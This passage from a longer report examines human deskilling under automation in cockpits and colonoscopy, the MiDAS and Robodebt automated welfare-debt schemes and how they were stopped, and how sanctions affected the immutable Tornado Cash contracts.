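An agency that has let its experts go may later need people to do the work themselves, because the AI has failed or somebody has overruled it. Whether people still can is easier to study in cockpits and hospitals than in offices, because airline pilots have long shared their work with automation and hospitals can compare what doctors find with and without AI.

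### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants. Its argument starts with the hard tasks that designers leave to operators because they cannot automate them. Operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

To take over an automated plant, a person needs skill with the controls, which fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a beginner again. They also need to understand how the plant behaves, which people learn by acting and seeing the results, and to know what it is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but somebody answering an alarm doesn't have that time. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so the job needs more skill than usual.

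Watching is hard too, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Alarms can watch instead, but they can also fail. If the company bought the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the automated plants of 1983 relied for monitoring on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice with real faults.

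### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. All of them had trained thoroughly in flying by hand, but only two still practised it with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, turned off.

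The pilots mostly still handled the aircraft well. On arrival, those flying entirely by hand missed one of 48 course assignments, compared with none on autopilot, and their speed and altitude errors were not significantly more common. They struggled more when breaking off a landing. In one of the two manual set-ups, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed 12 times out of 32.

The pilots had more trouble with reasoning than with hand-flying. None still practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer. When they had to, they missed an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. In the hand-flying tests, the average altitude error was under 1,000 feet. They also had trouble keeping track of their position, deciding on the next step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do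 worse at these tasks.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for the 16 volunteers, so they could not measure how much skill the volunteers had lost to automation. But they describe a 1971 experiment with a similar result. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots kept their hand-eye skills, but their reasoning skills deteriorated significantly. This is bad news for offices, because assessing a benefit claim relies more on reasoning than on hand-eye skill. A caseworker has to remember which rule applies next and notice a figure that cannot be right.

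The loss of Air France flight 447 is the best-known example of pilots taking over from an autopilot and failing. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals apparently blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was out of the cockpit. The two copilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but they did not recover from the stall, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft went from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people aboard (AeroSafety World, 2012).

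The copilots had to take over with unreliable instruments and almost no time to work out what was wrong, just as Bainbridge had feared. The crash is weaker evidence that automation had eroded their skill, because they may never have had the skill they needed. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes the French investigators' list of contributing causes, which included "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling". Cooperation in the cockpit also broke down, and the authorities had not made airlines replace the probes, even though they knew the probes could ice up.

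### Colonoscopies with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI can now mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to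 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, which was also lower than the original rate, although the difference could be due to chance.

The study did not randomise patients between the two periods, and other things besides AI changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Zhou (2025),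 in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap and thinks the adjustment probably missed some differences between the patients. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

Two later studies found no loss of skill. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre with AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection without AI did not decline across 4,712 matched examinations. However, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, notes that endoscopists found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, a steady detection rate does not prove that the examinations are as good as before.

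Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 Norwegian endoscopists work without AI, then with it, then without it again. Across 5,013 examinations, the researchers measured how often an endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The experienced endoscopists' rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The inexperienced endoscopists' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate. The experienced group's results are precise enough to make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, though the two studies counted different things. The inexperienced endoscopists had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss.

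Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unassisted work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. This does not explain the Japanese result, because AI was still in use there too. If the suggestion is right, though, the staff of an institution whose AI fails overnight would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, since they were relying on the AI the day before.

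### When skill does not come back

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (Battu, 2026) models mathematically how such a loss could become permanent. "Exploratory compression" means that people explore less because AI supplies an answer before they have looked for alternatives. In the June 2026 version, ready-made answers gradually entrench a person's thinking, which slows their response to new evidence. This entrenchment fades slowly once the AI is gone. A later revision uses simpler equations, in which skill can fall too far to recover.

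The revised model has three main variables. AI use, *a*, runs from 0 to 1. Exploration, *s*, is the searching and diagnosing that people still do themselves, and it falls as AI use rises: *s* = *s*₀ − *αa*. Adaptive capacity, *z*, also runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly people's skill at handling unfamiliar problems without help. With Battu's example settings, it changes at this rate:

d*z*/d*t* = 4*sz*²(1 − *z*) − (1 − *s*)*z*

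The part before the minus sign is renewal, the skill people build by exploring. They learn more from exploring if they already have some skill. The rest is decay, which speeds up as people explore less. When skill is low, halving it cuts renewal to about a quarter but only halves decay. Below a certain level, decay therefore exceeds renewal, and skill keeps falling even if people have stopped using AI.

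Battu sets *s*₀ at 0.85 and *α* at 0.6. Without AI, *s* is 0.85 and skill grows whenever it is between about 0.046 and 0.954. With full use of AI, *s* drops to 0.25 and skill falls from any level. Suppose skill starts at 0.95, people use AI for everything, and then the institution withdraws it.

| Time spent on full AI | Skill when AI stops | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | Back to 0.90 after about 1.9 |
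| 4 | 0.10 | Back to 0.90 after about 5.8 |
| 6 | 0.024 | Keeps falling towards zero |

In this model, skill passes the point of no return at about time 5.1. Nothing dramatic happens then, so an institution that did not test its staff would have no warning. Moderate use of AI is much safer. At half intensity, skill settles at about 0.71, but above 58% intensity it eventually collapses.

Battu's numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data, and the unit of time could be a month or a decade. The trap also depends on the assumption that renewal rises with the square of skill. If renewal rose in proportion to skill, people could recover from any level above zero under these settings. Beginners do learn, usually from someone who already knows the work, and Battu accepts that retraining could bring people back above the threshold. The trap is therefore most plausible for an institution that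 has also lost its teachers, which is a danger for agencies that have stopped hiring beginners. The colonoscopy studies do not test for this trap, because the endoscopists kept performing colonoscopies throughout.

### Keeping the ability to take over

An institution that can no longer do its work by hand is harder to control. An official may have the legal right to switch off the software, but if nobody can do its work, switching it off means no decisions get made. In a benefits office, that would stop payments, so the official would probably tolerate a lot of bad decisions first. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. Most public agencies also have to keep running, though they have days to react instead of minutes. Overriding a single decision takes skill too. A reviewer who has forgotten how to assess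 a claim can do little except approve the software's decision, even if the law requires human review.

Losing the staff who could refuse an order also makes the institution fragile, because the incumbent then has nobody to do the work when the AI fails.

The usual remedy is protected practice, meaning time set aside to do the work without automation. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that was impractical. Aviation guidelines now recommend that pilots regularly fly by hand. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes a warning from the airlines' trade association that continuous automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft. Battu proposes that people diagnose high-stakes unusual cases before they see the AI's answer, and that institutions periodically test staff on unfamiliar tasks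 without it.

A benefits office could have caseworkers decide a random sample of claims before seeing the software's decisions. Doing this one day a month would take about 5% of their time, and comparing the decisions would also reveal errors, which agencies often have no other way to count. Occasionally the office would need to process a whole day's claims by hand to test whether it has enough caseworkers as well as enough skill, because three excellent caseworkers may still be unable to do the work that eleven once did.

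Practice has limits, though. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. The Polish result is a harder problem. After AI was introduced, the endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more practice than any drill would provide, yet their detection rate fell. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI left them less motivated and less focused when it was off. If AI was the cause, the endoscopists had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas, so more practice would not necessarily restore their detection rate.

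### Whether better AI removes the need

If AI is good enough, keeping people in practice may be a waste of money. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals also found that AI improved detection, whatever the endoscopist's skill. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, as in the trials, and relying on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. The average detection rate would then be higher than without AI unless the AI was off more than 57% of the time.

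This argument is convincing for colonoscopy, since a hospital can usually postpone examinations until the system works again. Bainbridge herself accepted that some failures happen too fast for any human response. She wrote that these failures need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

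An institution could also use a second AI system as its fallback. During an outage, a system from another developer, running on separate computers, would probably be more useful than clerks who were out of practice. It would help less with mistakes that both systems make, as happened with Claudius and its chief executive.

But people also need to take over when the AI works perfectly and they object to what it is doing. Better AI does not help with this, because it only pursues its owner's goals more effectively. To change those goals, people have to understand the work well enough to say what should be different, and be able to manage without the system for a while, even if less well than it does. For example, a benefits office could switch its software off if its staff could pay everyone last month's amount by hand for a few weeks.

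## Automated benefit enforcement in Michigan and Australia

People may object to what an automated system does, know how to do its work by hand and have the law on their side, and still take years to stop it. This happened in Michigan, where the MiDAS software accused unemployed people of fraud, and in Australia, where a scheme called Robodebt demanded money that many welfare recipients did not owe. Unlike modern AI agents, both systems applied simple fixed rules, which makes it easier to separate the harm done by automation from the harm done by the officials in charge.

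### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the reports disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no reply arrived in time, it could determine that the claimant had committed fraud and set a penalty without any staff reviewing the case. Fraud requires intent, but mismatched records and unanswered questionnaires often have innocent causes.

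Sometimes the agency created the mismatch itself. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility for benefits depended on weekly earnings, so the agency averaged each quarter's wages across its weeks. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and claims $300 a week in benefits for the other eight. The employer reports $6,500 for the quarter, which averages $500 a week, so the worker appears to have had a job throughout the claim.

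If $500 a week is too much to qualify for any benefit, the agency demands the whole $2,400 back. Michigan law at the time also allowed a penalty of four times the sum involved in all but the smallest frauds, which adds $9,600. A worker who has done nothing wrong now owes $12,000, five times the benefit received, plus interest.

In 2016 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed more than 20,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made on its own and found that 93% were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). The agency then began reviewing roughly 28,000 cases that the computer had flagged but staff had also worked on. By May 2017 it had re-examined 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The two reviews had by then found more than 25,000 false accusations, with about half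 of the second batch still to check. The state eventually refunded about $21 million.

### Averaging in Australia

Robodebt made the same averaging mistake on a much larger scale. Australian welfare payments depended on a recipient's income in each fortnight, which the recipient had to report, but the tax office held employers' figures for longer periods. From July 2015, the Department of Human Services used software that spread the tax office figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the recipient had reported.

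According to Murphy's Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), when the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income. If the person did not send enough evidence by the deadline, the system treated the averaged figures as correct and sent a debt notice. The government could then take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts and add a penalty.

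In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A casual worker is employed by one company all year but gets no shifts for the first 13 fortnights, and claims the benefit during that time. In the last 13 fortnights, the worker earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. The worker's pay for the year totals $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

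| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | None claimed |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | $50 | None claimed |
| Alleged overpayment per fortnight | $450 | None |

The worker reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the system claims 13 × $450, or $5,850.

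Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also overstate what a person is owed. Under the same rules, a person who earns nothing one fortnight and $600 the next should receive $500 and then $250, an average of $375. Averaging the pay to $300 a fortnight gives $400 a fortnight.

The department knew before the scheme began that the method was inaccurate. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manual calculations, and just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure is not directly comparable with Michigan's 93%, because it counts every difference, including small ones and debts that were too low. But Australian law required the actual income for each fortnight, so a debt based only on averaging was invalid even if the amount was about right.

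Australia's federal government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of just over A$4,000 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the person's income had been steady. The new process bypassed the staff who had judged when to use averaging and left recipients to do the checking online. The online system failed so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries.

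### What kept the systems going

The government had a financial reason to continue Robodebt. The package that contained it was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. Once a government has budgeted for savings like these, anyone who proposes stopping the scheme has to explain where else the money will come from.

Robodebt continued because it was expected to save money, but it cost more than it recouped. Bill Shorten, the government services minister, quoted an official inquiry's estimate that the scheme had cost about $971 million to set up, run and wind back, with a net cost of $565 million. The difference implies that it recouped about $406 million.

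Michigan's agency had a more direct financial interest in finding fraud, because fraud penalties went into a contingent fund that the state could use for the agency's running costs. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Congressman Sander Levin called for a full audit of the fund after the 93% figure came out.

An agency funded by penalties depends less on legislators for money, just as some governments depend little on taxpayers. It also gains money when it wrongly accuses people, at least until it has to pay them back. But neither system was close to self-perpetuating, because Robodebt lost money and Michigan's legislators could change the penalties and the use of the fund at any time.

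Both systems also required recipients to disprove debts that the government would normally have to prove, and counted silence against them. Robodebt went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to find old payslips or ask former employers for records. Someone who had moved house or thrown the payslips away got the same result as someone who had lied. The software let the government send each additional letter for almost nothing, while a recipient might need days to answer it.

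Recipients who appealed often won. Murphy counted about 29 cases up to the end of May 2017 in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. The eventual total was at least 424, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, gave the first of five rulings explaining why the debts were unlawful.

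When it lost at the tribunal's first level, the government neither changed the scheme nor appealed. Rulings at that level were not public, but an appeal to the second level would have been. Not appealing meant that the welfare policy department was "shielded from the adverse publicity", according to the inquiry, which is quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

Some officials did not read the rulings. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read a key 2017 decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

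The tribunal could overrule the software and cancel a person's debt if their case got that far, but the software kept applying the same rule to everyone else. Appeals may even have helped the scheme survive, because they removed the people most able to fight it, one at a time.

Officials had also received clear warnings from colleagues. The Department of Human Services ran welfare payments, and the Department of Social Services set the policy. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015, another official there strongly advised against the plan. Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its briefing. The proposal to Cabinet stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

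By early 2017 the press had widely reported the scheme's problems. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the inquiry's finding that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, used information about individual recipients in the media to discredit complaints, which the inquiry called an abuse of power.

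### Automation or the people in charge

Robodebt averaged people's pay by simple division, which a clerk could have done with a calculator. Automation allowed the government to do this for many more people. An official who averages one person's pay has to open the file and may notice that the person was out of work for half the year. When software does the averaging and nobody has to open the file, even a weak debt claim becomes worth pursuing.

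In the Michigan reviews, 93% of findings made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 47.5% of those with some staff involvement. This is only a rough measure of how much difference staff made, because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random and staff may have handled the clearer ones. In 72% of the reversed findings that involved staff, the agency had averaged the claimant's quarterly wages. Staff who start from a wrong figure can do little good unless they have the freedom and time to question it. Staff involvement would therefore have reduced the number of false accusations in Michigan, but not to an acceptable level.

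The more important choice was what the software should do when two records disagreed. In Trelleborg, a significant change in someone's circumstances sends the file to a caseworker, whereas in Australia an unexplained discrepancy became a debt. The legal problem was the assumption about averages, not the automated matching. Many recipients answered the first letter with payslips or bank statements, and the government could lawfully calculate what they owed from those. If officials had kept the matching and dropped the assumption, the scheme would have been lawful but slower, and would have raised less money.

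People chose that assumption, and some of them knew it was legally doubtful, so most of the blame for Robodebt belongs to the incumbents. There is less evidence about what Michigan's managers knew. But the Associated Press reported that state auditors were still criticising the agency in January 2017 for being too slow to take delinquent employers to court. By automating its accusations against the unemployed while chasing employers half-heartedly, the agency made a choice about whom to pursue, even if nobody wrote it down.

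Automation in Australia reduced the number of people who could refuse to raise debts. Without software, the department would have needed a great many officials to raise hundreds of thousands of them, and each official would have had a chance to object. Objections of that sort may have delayed automation in Kungsbacka, the Swedish town where most of the social workers walked out. It is doubtful, though, that Australian officials would have refused. The inquiry described a public service under intense pressure to find savings, and the officials who did object, some of them senior, did not prevail.

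### How people stopped them

MiDAS made fraud findings on its own for 22 months. Claimants and their lawyers sued the agency in federal court in April 2015, and that August the agency had trained staff take over fraud decisions from the computer. The change did not help people who had already been accused. The agency did not review the computer's own findings until 2016, and Levin then pressed it to review the remaining findings.

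The agency quickly took away the computer's power to decide, but it kept the software. The agency's director, Dale (2023), wrote that work on a $78 million replacement had begun in 2022. In a response to state auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) acknowledged that an ageing system and dependence on its vendor had made changes harder. By then there were also errors in the opposite direction. Auditors found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low in at least 49.4% of cases over a 20-month period, partly because it had not programmed the software correctly, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential.

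Robodebt lasted more than four years, including two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling. Journalists and recipients had made it notorious by the end of 2016, but publicity alone did not end it. The scheme became hard to defend when legal challenges moved from the tribunal to the Federal Court, where a ruling would be public and apply to far more than one debt. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, brought a test case with help from a public legal aid service. On 19 November 2019 the law firm Gordon Legal started a class action. That month the government announced it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. On 27 November it agreed to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid, so it never defended the method at trial.

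Pressure also came from inside the government. According to a passage of the inquiry's report that Shorten read out, the first person to take steps to end the scheme was Renée Leon, the head of the Department of Human Services, not the minister who had claimed credit. Unlike the lawyers who objected in 2014, Leon had the authority to act on legal advice. But she acted only when the scheme was about to face a court, so it is hard to say how much she could have done without the lawsuits.

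The court cases needed someone willing to pay for them. Few recipients could have risked a lawsuit over a debt of a few thousand dollars. Gordon Legal charged no fee unless it won, and it promised to cover the lead claimants if they had to pay the government's costs. Murphy doubted that anyone could have brought the class action otherwise. Without legal aid or class actions, Australia might have kept Robodebt for much longer, even with the same tribunal and newspapers.

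### Compensation and accountability

In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people wrongly accused through MiDAS could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state settled later that year for $20 million.

Australia has paid far more. In 2020 the government promised to refund the $751 million it had collected and cancelled the unpaid debts. In 2021 Murphy approved a further settlement of $112 million. He called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and said that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

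The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) weakened that conclusion. It had legal powers to obtain evidence, and it made public thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. It relied heavily on officials' emails and briefings to work out who had known what. Two recipients then sought to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers.

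The government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, and Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. Compensation accounts for $475 million of the total, including a $35 million commission for the company that funded the litigation. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750. Those who paid nothing can receive $1,000 if they show the demand harmed them. Anyone seeking more can ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt claim contributed to the death.

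According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028. Some people will have waited more than a decade for compensation.

AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That matches the sum of the two settlements and all $1.763 billion of withdrawn debts, but the government had never collected about $1 billion of those debts. If AAP added these amounts, its total overstates what the government paid out.

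The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) records that the NACC decided in June 2024 not to investigate, essentially because it thought an investigation would add nothing of value. The NACC later reversed that decision, and its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two officials had acted corruptly. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015, while the proposal for Cabinet was being prepared. In 2017, Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

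The anti-corruption commission concluded that the other four did not act corruptly. They included Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the legal objections had disappeared from the proposal. The anti-corruption commission blamed the departments for the fact that he didn't realise their advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. These findings are compatible, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, but they leave future ministers with little personal reason to ask it.

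The Royal Commission also proposed changes to make such a scheme easier to detect. Agencies would publish the rules behind automated decisions, a public body would audit them, and officials would have to tell senior staff about important tribunal rulings. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Publishing the rules would have helped recipients in 2015, because anyone who knew that the software divided annual pay by 26 could have spotted the mistake, but it would have done less about the officials, who already knew.

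## Tornado Cash: software that no one can switch off

Robodebt took years to stop, but the Australian government could end it as soon as the officials in charge decided to. Nobody has that power over Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, because its developers gave up their ability to change it or turn it off. When the US government banned Americans from using it in 2022, the software kept working, but most of its users left. It still needed people to use it, even though, unlike a benefits office or a shop, it didn't need anyone to run it.

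### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, usually payments in a digital currency. Thousands of independent computers, called nodes, each hold a copy that anyone can read, and there is no central copy. New transactions join the record in batches called blocks, each linked to the one before. Nodes reject any block that breaks the rules, for example by spending the same money twice. A bank can correct its own ledger, but to change an old entry on a blockchain, someone would have to persuade the people who run the other nodes to change their copies too.

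Tornado Cash runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015 whose currency is ether (ETH). People hold ether at numbered addresses, which they control with secret keys. Anyone can see the payments between addresses, but not the names of the people who control them.

Ethereum also stores programs called smart contracts, each of which has its own address and can hold ether. A smart contract does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction. The nodes then run the program and record the result. A simple contract might hold a deposit and release it to whoever supplies the right password. Whoever sends the transaction pays a fee for the computing, so the contract needs no funds of its own to keep running.

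Developers can keep the power to change a contract, for instance by giving one address an administrator's rights. They can also give up that power by transferring those rights to an address that nobody has the key to. After that, nobody can change the contract, remove it from the blockchain, or take the power back.

### How the developers gave up control

Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and Roman Storm were among the developers who put Tornado Cash on Ethereum in 2019. Its main contracts are pools that each accept deposits of one fixed size, such as 1 ETH or 100 ETH. A depositor keeps a secret that works like a receipt, and can later use it to withdraw the same amount to a different address. The contract checks a cryptographic proof that the receipt is valid and unused, but the proof doesn't reveal which deposit it belongs to. If 1,000 people have each put 1 ETH into a pool, an observer has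 a one in a thousand chance of guessing whose money is coming out. Each user's privacy depends on other people's deposits, so a pool with a single depositor provides none.

Some people had good reasons to use Tornado Cash. One man used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would target him, according to Judge Willett's appeals court opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). North Korean hackers also used it to launder stolen money.

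At first, the developers could update the pools. In 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which at least 20 contracts, including the pools, became permanent. Holders of a new token called TORN formed a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that governs software through votes recorded on a blockchain. They could vote on some optional features but had no power over the pools. In May 2023 an attacker seized full control of the voting, and the price of TORN immediately fell by 40%, but the attacker had no control over the pool contracts.

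Giving up control therefore protected depositors from a takeover, but it also meant that nobody could fix a flaw in the pools, block a thief from using them, or adapt the rules. Software did only the routine work. An institution can work this way only if its task is very narrow and never changes. Returning 1 ETH to whoever holds a valid receipt is such a task, unlike deciding who qualifies for social assistance.

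### What the sanctions did

On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions, blacklisted Tornado Cash. The U.S. Department of the Treasury said that more than $7 billion had been laundered through it since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group (*U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash*, 2022). A Dutch court later put the total at over $2 billion. Americans could no longer legally deal with the pools, but OFAC could not remove them, so the sanctions could only work by changing what people did.

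*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured how the sanctions affected Tornado Cash's use on Ethereum, with data from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell 74%, from about 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards. Average weekly withdrawals fell 69%, from about 1,093 to 341. Some use could have continued even with full compliance, because the sanctions applied mainly to Americans and people in the United States.

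*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports a steeper fall of more than 90% within a month, from over 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum. The 3,800 figure is more likely a peak than an average. At that rate, users would have made about half a million deposits before the sanctions, but the same study counts only about 202,000 on Ethereum up to June 2025. The New York Fed's averages fit that total much better.

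Far more of the money stayed in the pools than the number of transactions suggests. Brownworth and colleagues found that the three smaller ether pools held more on average after the sanctions than before, while the 100 ETH pool shrank. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months. But subtracting their count of withdrawals from their count of deposits leaves about 148,000 ETH in the pools in June 2025, which suggests a much smaller loss. Some of that ether may belong to people who lost their receipts or were afraid to withdraw.

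New users kept arriving too. In about the first eight weeks after the announcement, 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ETH, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). Only 75 of them had used the pools before. The study suggests that these depositors were trying to get around exchanges' bans on addresses linked to Tornado Cash.

The United States lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but use had not recovered by June, when Cristodaro and colleagues' data end. They think each departure reduced the privacy of the remaining users, which led more of them to leave. This is plausible, but they had no similar service that escaped sanctions to compare it with, and they could not see whether users had moved to other tools. The sudden drop in August 2022 is strong evidence that the sanctions drove people away, but it is less clear why they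 stayed away.

### What still depended on people

The pools relied on people for several things, and the sanctions affected each of them differently.

| What the pools rely on | Who supplies it | What happened after the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that process transactions | Companies and individuals who assemble, add and check blocks | Most large block builders eventually refused, but others carried on |
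| Websites | Anyone who hosts one | The main sites went offline |
| Relay services | Outsiders who pay a user's network fee in return for a cut | OFAC listed them too, though the pools work without them |
| A crowd of users | Depositors | Weekly deposits on Ethereum fell by about three-quarters |
| A currency with value | Everyone who accepts ether | The United States did not sanction ether itself |

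The most direct way to stop the pools was through the machines that run Ethereum. Until September 2022, miners added Ethereum's blocks. The *Mixers* study found that one group of miners, Ethermine, stopped processing Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals after the sanctions. Since September 2022, anyone who locks up 32 ETH as security can enter a random draw to add the next block. The winner usually takes a ready-made block from a specialist called a builder, who chooses the transactions in it. Brownworth and colleagues found that 12 builders made about 79% of the blocks.

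For a year, several large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. In August 2023 a federal court upheld the sanctions, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89% of blocks were excluding them. Among the 12 builders, nearly all the remaining Tornado Cash transactions then went through one company, Titan Builder, which had made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks since February 2023. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile.

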